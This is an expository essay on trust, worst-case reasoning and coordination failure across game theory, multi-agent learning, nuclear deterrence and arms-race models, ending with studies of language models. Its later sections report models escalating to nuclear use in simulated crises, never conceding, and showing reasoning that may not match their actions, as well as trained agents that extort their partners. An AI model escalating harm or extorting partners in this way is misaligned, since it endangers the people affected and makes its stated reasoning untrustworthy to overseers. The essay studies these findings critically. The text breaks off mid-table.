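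Unlike pure pessimists, people often trust others more than their beliefs would justify. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews two earlier studies in which participants could give a partner 5 dollars in the hope of getting 10 back. On average, participants put the chance that their partner would return the money at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but 79% and 90% of partners did. Participants also named the lowest odds at which they would bet 5 dollars to win 10 in a lottery. Based on their own answers, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did.

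Dunning and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a social norm against refusing to trust someone, because refusal implies an insult to their character. The norm leads people to collect evidence that they would not seek based on their expectations alone. It is also fragile, as two further studies showed. Students chose between a sure $5 and an option that paid $10 or nothing depending on their partner, much like the choice between the hare and the stag. In the two studies, 63% and 56% of students took the risk when the partner responded to a decision to trust, but only 31% and 36% did when both players chose at the same time in a version presented as a prisoner's dilemma. Students' expectations were somewhat lower in the second version, but not by enough to explain the drop.

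One-sided feedback may bias people's choices longest when they are trying to avoid harm. In *The road not taken*, participants chose repeatedly between two identical options after misleading early results had made one look better. They kept favouring that option when the reward was escaping something unpleasant, but the researchers found no lasting bias when the reward was money. These experiments involved no partner, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

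### Low regret and mutual defection

A learning algorithm can fall into a similar trap without assuming the worst about anyone. Many algorithms for repeated decisions aim for low external regret, which is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,o_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,o_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, $o_t$ is the partner's, and $u$ is the learner's payoff. The first sum is what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves. A good algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever the partner does, and so earns at least the security level.

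de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, explain what goes wrong when the partner responds to the learner. Suppose the partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one player defects), 100 rounds give these results:

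| Learner | Earns | Best single action against the same moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 103 | Defect, for 103 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | Defect, for 400 | 100 |

The defector has no external regret because its partner defected in every round but the first, and defecting is the best reply to that. External regret is calculated as if the partner's defections were fixed, although the defector caused them. The cooperator earns almost three times as much but has a regret of 1 per round, so an algorithm that minimises external regret learns to defect.

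De Farias and Megiddo's alternative, the Strategic Experts Algorithm, chooses among several complete strategies. It follows one strategy for a number of rounds, records what that strategy actually earned, and usually picks the one with the best record. It also tries strategies at random, but less often over time. Each time it returns to a strategy, it uses that strategy for more rounds.

These longer trials matter because tit-for-tat takes a round to respond. If the learner starts cooperating after a spell of defection, it gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one. If it starts defecting after a spell of cooperation, it gets 4 and then 1 each time. Over a single round, defection earns 4 and cooperation earns 0. Over three rounds, both average 2. Over ten rounds, cooperation averages 2.7 and defection 1.3.

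In the long run the algorithm does as well as if it had followed its best strategy from the start, provided that the partner is "flexible". A partner is flexible if the average payoff from each strategy settles to a value that doesn't depend on what happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards a learner choosing between always cooperating and always defecting. A partner who never cooperates again after one defection is not flexible, and the learner may lose that partner's cooperation by trying defection once. No algorithm can rule out every loss of this kind. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent who becomes easy to beat only if the learner's opening moves match a secret sequence, which the learner could know only if someone, such as a mentor, revealed it.

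### Counting how the partner would have responded

Policy regret corrects the benchmark by letting the partner's moves change along with the learner's:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t^{\pi},o_t^{\pi})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,o_t).$$

The first sum is now what the learner would have earned by following another policy $\pi$ from the start, with the partner responding to that policy. Always cooperating would have earned 300 against tit-for-tat, so a learner that always defects has a policy regret of at least 197 after 100 rounds.

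*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings, any play with low external regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. This conflict disappears when the partner is a self-interested player using an algorithm of the same general kind, because play with no external regret then has no policy regret either. Two such learners can therefore end up defecting against each other with no policy regret, since neither could have drawn the other into cooperation by always choosing the same action. Policy regret, unlike external regret, does not penalise cooperation with a responsive partner, but minimising it does not ensure that two learners will cooperate.

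Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that Arora's version compares the learner only with fixed actions and assumes partners who hardly respond to recent play. Their own version also compares the learner with strategies that react to the partner. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret. With the paper's payoffs, they earn 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, minimising the new kinds of regret could lead to more cooperative play and higher payoffs.

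The guarantees need strong assumptions, some of which are necessary for any algorithm. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can't always keep this regret low if its partner has a perfect memory, since one early move might then change everything that follows. The strategies the learner is compared with must also have imperfect memories and change slowly.

One of the algorithms, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, needs a partner whose behaviour barely depends on the history of play. With two players, the probability of any action by the partner may vary by a factor of at most 8/7 from one history to another. For example, a partner that cooperates 80% of the time after one history must cooperate at least 77% of the time after every other. Tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating ranges from 100% to zero, so the theorem for this algorithm does not cover tit-for-tat, the partner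 that motivated the approach.

### The climbing game

Partners who want exactly the same thing can also learn their way to a poor outcome. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a game in which both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Column plays first | Column plays second | Column plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
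| Row plays first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first and second actions can both lead to −30, while the third never gives less than 0. Two maximin players who do not randomise therefore choose the third action and get 5 each instead of 11. If they can randomise, they do slightly worse. The column player then chooses its first action 13% of the time, which guarantees it an average of at least 1.4, but the row player still chooses its third action, so they average only 4.4 each.

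Ordinary learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiments did better than this but still missed the best outcome. Each learner starts by exploring at random, so the row player's three actions initially average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both learners soon settle on their third actions, which pays 5. Then the row player finds that its second action pays 6, and the column player also switches to its second action, which pays 7. They stay there because a player who tries the first action alone gets −30, and they would both have to switch to it at the same time to get 11.

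*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term relative overgeneralisation for this failure. Players settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn a higher reward on average with an arbitrary partner. The learners are not designed to be pessimistic, but they judge an action by results that include their partner's early mistakes, and they stop trying it before the partner has improved.

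More information about the game does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observed their partner's actions and estimated the payoff of every combination. These learners did little better, because they still weighted each payoff by how often the partner had chosen the corresponding action. A learner could correctly estimate that the best combination paid 11 and still expect −30 from trying for it.

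Many modern systems train each agent with a centralised critic, which estimates the value of all the agents' actions together. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game, a centralised critic gives each agent the same updates on average as its own critic would. The centralised critic can accurately estimate the value of the best joint action, but each agent's update still averages over what its partner currently does.

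### Learners that are optimistic on purpose

Researchers responded by making cooperative learners optimistic about their teammates. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a version of Q-learning that never lowers an estimate. In the climbing game, each learner keeps the highest payoff it has received from each action. After enough exploration, its estimates are 11 for the first action, 7 for the second and 5 or 6 for the third, so both players choose the first. This makes sense when payoffs are not random, because any lower payoff must have come from a poor match between the players' actions.

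When payoffs are random, a low result may be due to the partner's action or to bad luck, and a high one may be due to good luck. Suppose that the payoff when both agents choose their second action is 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. The optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers it to the reliable 11. The greedy agent makes the same mistake in offline learning, but here further trials can never lower the estimate. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat include randomness among the main reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate.

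Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that lowers an estimate after a bad result, but more slowly than it raises one after a good result. If the downward rate is a tenth of the upward rate, then against a random partner the row player's estimates settle near 6.7 for the first action and 4.2 for the third, so the player keeps trying the first. But the player's estimate for the noisy pair of second actions would settle near 12.7, well above 11.

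No single ratio of the downward rate to the upward rate solves both problems in this example. The ratio must be below 20% for the learner to prefer the first action while its partner is still choosing at random, but above 27% for it to value the noisy pair at less than 11. Lenient learning doesn't require a fixed ratio. A lenient learner ignores most low rewards at first, when its partner is still making mistakes, and fewer later, when a low reward is more likely to reflect the action's real value.

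Optimists can also fail to coordinate on one good outcome, as Littman's friend-learners did when two equilibria tied. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a game where the players earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third. They lose 10 if one chooses the first and the other the third, and earn 2 if both choose their second. Learners that valued each action by the highest payoff it could earn did poorly. Learners that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the action needed for that payoff earned 10 every time.

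More recent work has brought optimism to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimate. They compute each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average, and make the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces negative advantages with zero, so that a teammate's mistake does not push an agent away from a good action. The method outperformed strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. The tasks included simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked.

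In these tasks, teammates share a reward, so none of them gains by exploiting another's optimism. A partner with its own interests might gain from doing so, so an agent testing such a partner would need to limit how much it could lose.

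## When does one side's caution provoke conflict?

Some precautions frighten others, unlike a hunter's choice to settle for hares, which may waste its partner's effort but isn't a threat. A country that fears attack may buy weapons, and its neighbours see the weapons without knowing that fear is the reason. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

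Worst-case reasoning can hide this effect. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage, but if both countries did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent money. The memo therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

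*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives the later example of Richard Perle, who became a US assistant secretary of defense and said that the United States should build up its arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. He argued that the arms would be needed if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it wasn't. Such caution makes sense against a danger that doesn't react to it, such as rain, but a peaceful Soviet Union might see the new arms as a threat and respond in kind.

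### The burglar and the surprise attack

A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling used this example in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) to introduce a problem of the nuclear age. He asked whether such fears could reinforce each other between two rational players until a small initial risk became a large one.

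The version in Schelling (1980) starts with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth $h$ to the attacker and $-h$ to the victim, and if both attack at once, both get 0. Since $h$ is below 1, both sides prefer peace. However, there is a known probability $P$ that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality or by accident. Holding back is then worth $(1-P)-Ph$ and attacking is worth $(1-P)h$, so attacking is better only if

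$$P > 1-h.$$

If $h$ is 0.5, a player attacks when the risk is above 50%. If $h$ is 0.9, a risk of just over 10% is enough.

Schelling found that fear of the other side's fear does not gradually raise the chance of attack in this game. With $h$ at 0.5 and a known risk of 20% on each side, neither side chooses to attack, and each can see that the other has no reason to. If one side's risk rises to 80%, both attack for certain.

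A spiral can start when fear makes a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose each side has a warning system and attacks when the alarm sounds. A side that becomes more worried will make its system more sensitive so that it misses fewer real attacks, but this also causes more false alarms, which makes that side more dangerous. The other side notices and makes its own system more sensitive. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the process can either settle down or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

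A maximin player attacks however small $P$ is, because its worst case is $-h$ if it holds back and 0 if it attacks.

### When the worst case favours restraint

For a maximin player, the worst result of striking first is a fight in which both sides attack, and the worst result of waiting is being struck unprepared. Pessimism therefore favours striking first when being struck unprepared is worse, and waiting when mutual attack is worse. Suppose mutual attack costs each side 2 in Schelling's game, with $h$ still at 0.5. The worst case is now −2 for attacking and −0.5 for waiting, so the pessimist waits. An expected-value player also waits, however likely it thinks an attack is.

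Jervis makes the same distinction. He thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma. But if mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken (also called Hawk-Dove), in which a cautious side gives way and a determined rival can exploit it.

In 1914, each side believed that whoever moved first on land could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a decisive advantage, so the armies rushed to attack. The same countries' navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defences made it impossible to destroy a fleet in its harbour. The belief about land war was wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued in 1978 that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches. Ten years later he was less sure that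 this knowledge would have prevented the war, since Germany's leaders also believed that time was against them.

If the problem is fear of a surprise attack, a country may gain by making its rival less vulnerable to one. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against such an attack. Schelling compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

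Scholars still disagree about how much such measures can achieve. Jervis thought states could largely escape the dilemma when defence is easier than attack and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete.

### How one group's refusal can unravel cooperation

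Even when aggressors are rare, their existence can change what everyone else does. Suppose a population consists of ten equal groups, and its members meet in random pairs. The first group never cooperates. Each later group $k$ cooperates only if the share of the population that cooperates exceeds

$$1-\frac{k-1}{10}.$$

The second group thus needs a share above 90%, the third needs one above 80%, and the tenth needs one above 10%. The first group's refusal limits cooperation to 90%, which is not enough for the second group. When the second group refuses too, at most 80% can cooperate, which is not enough for the third. This continues down to the tenth group, which also refuses because it would be cooperating alone, at exactly 10%.

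The stag hunt produces this pattern if hares are worth different amounts to different hunters. A shared stag is still worth 5 to everyone, but a hare is worth 4.5 to the second group, 4 to the third, and so on down to 0.5 for the tenth. The first group could consist of maximin hunters. If they were the only ones to hunt hare, everyone else could earn 4.5 on average by hunting stag. After the unravelling, the tenth group earns 0.5. Its members are right to expect everyone else to hunt hare, and they are not unusually suspicious.

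A small change can stop the chain. If the second group needed a share above 85% instead of 90%, it could keep cooperating despite the first group's refusal, and so could every group after it. The chain continues only if each refusal leaves another group short of the share it needs.

### Baliga and Sjöström's arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved a general version of this argument for two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one country's payoff.

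| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Country builds | $-c$ | $\mu-c$ |
| Country does not build | $-d$ | 0 |

Here $c$ is the country's cost of building, $\mu$ is the benefit of being the only one with the new weapons, and $d$ is the harm from being the only one without them. Each country knows its own cost but not its rival's. All possible costs are below $d$, so being unarmed against an armed rival is the worst outcome for everyone. A country with a cost below $\mu$ builds whatever its rival does, which makes it a committed aggressor. Every other country would most like neither side to build, but it builds if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. If that probability is $p$, the country builds when

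$$c \le (1-p)\,\mu + p\,d.$$

Suppose $d$ is 10, $\mu$ is 0.08, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Committed aggressors have costs below 0.08, so there is a 1% chance that a given country is one.
2. Every country therefore faces at least a 1% risk that its rival will build. This makes building worthwhile for any country with a cost below about 0.18, which raises the risk to 2.2%.
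3. A risk of 2.2% draws in countries with slightly higher costs and raises the risk to 3.8%, then 5.7%, then 8%.
4. The risk passes 50% at the twelfth step and reaches 100% at the fifteenth.

Each country can reason through these steps before either has built anything. Both are then certain to build, at an average loss of 4 each, although there is a 98% chance that neither is an aggressor.

The condition for this result is that

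$$F(c)\,d \ge c\quad\text{for every possible cost } c,$$

where $F(c)$ is the probability that a country's cost is $c$ or less. Suppose every country with a cost below $c$ builds. A country with cost $c$ then faces a risk of $F(c)$, and its expected loss from staying unarmed is $F(c)\,d$. If that is always at least as large as the cost of building, each type of country gives the next one a reason to build, and the chain never breaks.

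The condition can fail if countries with low costs are rare. Suppose $F(c)=(c/8)^2$ and $\mu$ is 0.8, so that aggressors still make up 1%. The same reasoning now stops when only 1.3% of countries would build, because too few countries have costs just above those of the aggressors. An arms race is still possible if each country expects the other to build.

The countries in this model maximise expected value. A maximin country would build at any cost, because $-c$ is always better than $-d$, so its rivals would have as much reason to fear it as they would an aggressor. In the first example, if 1% of countries used maximin, they would set off the same chain even if $\mu$ were zero and nobody could gain by arming alone.

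### How cheap talk can restore restraint

Baliga and Sjöström then let the countries send each other a message before they decide. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and not binding. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful, which makes it hard to see how messages could help. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain if countries with low costs of arming simply said "Hawk" and those with high costs said "Dove".

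A less obvious arrangement works if committed aggressors are rare enough. It divides countries into three types by cost:

| Type | Cost of building | Message | Builds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Hawk | The rival says Dove |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | The rival says Hawk |

No type of country gains by sending a different message. A very tough country says "Dove" because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. A normal country says "Dove" to avoid an arms race and accepts a small risk of being deceived. A fairly tough country cares most about making the same choice as its rival, so it says "Hawk" to be sure of what its rival will do.

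The messages break the chain because they separate the fairly tough countries from the rest. This leaves a gap in costs between the very tough and the normal countries among those that say "Dove". The very tough may still build, but they are too few to make building worthwhile for the normal countries.

In the first example, about 14% of countries are very tough, 6% fairly tough and 80% normal. Without talk, both countries always build. With talk, neither builds in 65% of pairs, both build in 13%, and only one builds in 22%. If committed aggressors are one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, neither country builds in 95% of pairs. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a small enough $\mu$ can make the chance of building as small as desired.

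This harms normal countries when they meet a very tough one. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that sometimes prevents an arms race must sometimes let an aggressor arm alone against a peaceful rival. They give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of an insincere "Dove" message. A maximin country wouldn't accept this risk. Its rival could always be lying, so its worst case without weapons remains $-d$, and it builds them no matter what the rival says. Talk is also useless if striking or arming first is so advantageous that most countries would do it even against a peaceful rival.

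### Is the rival frightened or aggressive?

A government facing a hostile rival has to judge which of two problems it has. In what Jervis calls the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility. Threats make this worse, and reassurance could stop it. In the deterrence model, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight. The aggressor sees reassurance as weakness, so only a credible threat might stop it.

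Jervis argues that people who favour one model over the other mostly disagree about a particular rival's intentions. Rising tension does not show which model fits. Relations between the United States and Japan steadily worsened in the 1930s, but he thinks this largely revealed a real conflict over China, because Japan was willing to risk defeat to dominate the country.

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders with peaceful intentions tend to assume that everyone knows they are peaceful, so they take a defensive reaction as a sign of aggression. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would understand that the troops were no threat. After China entered the Korean War, American leaders concluded that it must be deeply hostile to the United States. Threatening acts are also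 easier to notice than cooperative ones, such as the Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War. But the British leaders who tried to appease Hitler underestimated his hostility.

Since intentions are hard to judge, Jervis recommends policies that would not be disastrous if a government misjudged them. This is a worst-case rule, but its uncertainty set includes both a frightened rival that might react badly to threats and an aggressor that might exploit concessions. Such policies must combine firmness with credible reassurance, and Jervis admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

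### Nuclear crises played by language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several language models of the time tended to escalate in simplified simulations of conflict.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, two players led rival nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally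 turning into a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

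The 14% figure for GPT-5.2 represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models' written reasoning sometimes mentions fear and worst-case thinking. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply, because backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. GPT-5.2 wrote that the threat to its survival and the lack of time "risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Payne does not count how often such beliefs appear.

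The models' predictions suggest that pessimism about the opponent was not the main cause of escalation. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, Gemini overestimated its opponents' next actions by 55 points on average, and GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43. Claude was off by only 6, yet it used tactical nuclear weapons and threatened strategic attack in more games than either other model. Deadlines changed behaviour the most. GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 points in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one, where holding back could mean certain defeat. With only three models, this is weak evidence that the prospect of defeat drove escalation more than pessimism about the opponent did.

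The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory was zero-sum, and the side that took the more extreme action usually gained some. Unlike in Schelling's game, peace had no value of its own. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint made it lose every time to the other models. The models may have been playing a competitive game to win, so their choices may be weak evidence of what they would do if both sides could gain from peace.

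The prompts may also have encouraged suspicion. One side's prompts described its opponent as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts and kept their styles when they switched sides. The prompts therefore don't fully explain the models' behavior, but they could still have made all three more aggressive.

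Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. The models' written reasoning may not explain their actions, since GPT-5.2 often described the danger it was in and then did nothing about it. A better test of whether pessimism causes escalation would give both sides something to gain from peace and vary only the prompt's description of the opponent.

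## Do pessimistic or competitive training methods make AI systems worse partners?

A prompt can make a language model suspicious for one game, as the prompts in Payne's simulated crises may have done. Training could have a more lasting effect. A system that has learned to expect the worst, or has practised only against opponents, might treat its partners the same way. Researchers have found pessimistic learners that coordinate badly and language models that rarely forgive. But they have not shown that pessimism is the cause, and several of the results have a better explanation.

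### Conservative Q-Learning in teams

Kumar and colleagues designed Conservative Q-Learning for a single agent. The method lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on teams in a task called Spread, where a team has to cover as many landmarks as it has agents, without agents colliding or heading for the same landmark. The agents learned from a fixed record of earlier play. As the team grew from one agent to five, the method's improvement over the policy that had produced the record shrank dramatically.

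Pan and colleagues then gave each agent its own landmark and rewarded it only for getting close to that landmark. Here, adding agents did not reduce the improvement, so the problem comes from having to coordinate. One agent's failure can spoil the result for the whole team. For example, if each agent has a 90% chance of learning its part, all five members of a team learn theirs only 59% of the time.

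The pessimism in this method concerns unfamiliar actions. The agents have no reason to expect sabotage from a teammate, so the experiment provides little evidence about distrust. Pan and colleagues also traced the failure to the search for a policy, not to the pessimistic value estimates. Their agents improve in small steps that raise the estimated value, so they can get stuck on an action that is better than its close neighbours but much worse than the best one available. More training did not help. Making 20 policy updates per step instead of one left the score almost unchanged (264 against 268), and raising the learning rate tenfold cut it to 100.

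Their remedy, OMAR, still learns pessimistic value estimates and changes only the search. At each training step it does the following for every agent:

1. Draw a batch of candidate actions at random and score them with the pessimistic estimates.
2. Draw further batches, each centred closer to the actions that scored well.
3. Pick the action $\hat a$ with the highest score among the candidates and the policy's current choice.
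4. Adjust the policy $\pi$ to increase

$$(1-\tau)\,Q(o,\pi(o))-\tau\,(\pi(o)-\hat a)^2,$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy moves towards $\hat a$. Because the candidates are scattered, one of them may land near a better action that small steps would never reach.

On a similar navigation task, where an expert team scores 100, OMAR raised the score from 24 to 34 with data from random behaviour and from 98 to 115 with expert data. The pessimistic estimates therefore contained useful information that the original search had not found. But Pan and colleagues' comparison of team sizes included only pessimistic learners, so it cannot show whether the performance of learners without pessimism would also have declined.

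### Learning from a recording of a partner

*Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) shows a coordination failure in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) without any pessimism. The paper uses games simple enough to solve by hand and gives the agents the exact reward function. In one game, two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and both receive the product $xy$, so they do well if they choose large numbers with the same sign.

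Many offline methods train each agent to respond as well as possible to what its partner did in the data. In this game, the first agent therefore raises $x$ if the average recorded $y$ is positive and lowers it if the average is negative, whatever its partner is doing now. In one of Tilbury and colleagues' datasets, the average was −0.02 for $x$ and 0.04 for $y$, so training pushes $x$ up and $y$ down. Suppose both agents start at 0.5, which earns them 0.25, and each update adds the partner's recorded average to each agent's number. After 25 updates, $x$ is 1.5 and $y$ is 0, so they earn nothing. After 50, $x$ is 2.5 and $y$ is −0.5, and they lose 1.25 because each agent has kept responding to its partner's recorded actions instead of its current ones.

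More varied data can make this worse. For an agent learning alone, Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends only on how well the record covers good behaviour, so extra data on bad actions does no harm. That guarantee does not extend to teams. In another of Tilbury and colleagues' games, the best joint choice is for both agents to pick about 0.61, which earns 0.56. If the record contains only that choice, the agents learn it. If the recorded actions are scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1, each agent learns to pick 0.24, and together they earn 0.15. If the record is centred on zero, they learn to pick zero and earn nothing, however much data they have.

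Agents that practise together can recover from such mistakes, because new data shows them what their partners now do. Tilbury and colleagues partly imitate this by drawing more often on recorded joint actions that resemble the agents' current ones. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, generate new data instead. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the recorded episodes. It then produces an episode $\tau$ with a probability roughly proportional to

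$$p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid o_t)^{\lambda},$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that the agents' current policies would together take the actions $a_t$ after observing $o_t$. A larger $\lambda$ favours episodes in which everyone behaves as they now would, so each agent trains with an up-to-date picture of its teammates. The factor $p_{\text{data}}$ keeps the episodes similar to those in the record.

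CODA solved the kind of coordination game that earlier methods had failed to solve, and did well on simulated robots in which separate agents control the joints. It also remains cautious about behaviour missing from the record. Caution about unfamiliar actions is thus compatible with good teamwork, at least when the agents can learn how their partners are changing. Hedman and colleagues point out that including every agent's actions in the value estimates is not enough, because the recorded actions are still out of date.

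### What competitive practice teaches

Language-model developers have a different worry. A model that learns maximin in zero-sum games, where it is the right strategy, might also apply it where both sides can gain. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models on zero-sum games against copies of themselves and reports that their reasoning improves on other tasks. *Stratagem* (2026) keeps this approach, using noughts and crosses, a simplified poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game.

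*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. It trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on different games and then tested them on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. The table shows scores in two reduced versions of the game, on a scale where 100 is the theoretical best.

| Training games | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
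|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Both competitive games | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| All three games | 54.3 | 36.8 |

The third row suggests that a model trained only on competitive games becomes a poor teammate, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that training must include cooperative games. The first two rows are hard to reconcile with this, because training on either competitive game alone produced a model that played Mini Hanabi nearly as well as the specialist.

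The scores also depended heavily on technical choices. When the model learned noughts and crosses by playing against a fixed expert opponent instead of copies of itself, its Mini Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 34.9. It fell by about the same amount when Yuan and colleagues removed the part of their algorithm that credits individual turns. Because these choices changed the score so much, the low score in the third row is weak evidence against competitive training.

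Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in AutoGen, a system in which several copies of a model cooperate on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The untrained model averaged 79.1%. Training on both competitive games raised the average to 80.3%, and training on all three games raised it to 82.2%. The poker and Hanabi specialists both averaged 81.5%. Competitive training therefore made the models slightly better at this kind of teamwork.

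None of these tests gives a player a reason to betray its partner. Hanabi players share a single score, so a completely selfish player tries as hard as a generous one. Each model also played with a copy of itself. The tests therefore measure skill, and provide little evidence of how the models predict others will act or whether they would act selfishly if interests conflicted.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of mixed motives. Agents that trained with a varied pool of partners, some learning and others following fixed strategies, came to cooperate. The variety forced them to work out what kind of partner they were facing, an ability the paper identifies as critical. Agents that trained only with one fixed, adaptable partner learned to extort it. When two such extortionists met, each pushed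 the other towards cooperation. The range of training partners strongly affected how agents behaved in these experiments, and neither extortion nor cooperation required an agent to expect the worst.

### A test that could isolate pessimism

No published study seems to have tested whether zero-sum training makes a model expect the worst of its partners. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can't test this, because pessimistic, selfish and competitive players all defect. The stag hunt is more informative, because even a selfish player does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates.

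Researchers could train some copies of one model on zero-sum games and others on equally difficult games with a shared reward, and give a third group no extra training. Each copy would then play the stag hunt, where a player gets 5 points for hunting stag with its partner, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Before playing, it would see how often its partner had hunted stag with other players. Some partners would have hunted stag in 4 of 5 games and others in 80 of 100.

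Both records suggest an 80% chance of cooperation, which makes the stag worth 4. But the usual margin of error is about 35 percentage points for the short record and 8 for the long one. A pessimist that subtracts this margin from the chance of cooperation values the stag at about 2.2 after the short record and 3.6 after the long one, so it chooses the stag only after the long one. In a third condition, the partner would already have committed to the stag.

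| Player | Stag in 4 of 5 hunts | Stag in 80 of 100 hunts | Partner committed to stag |
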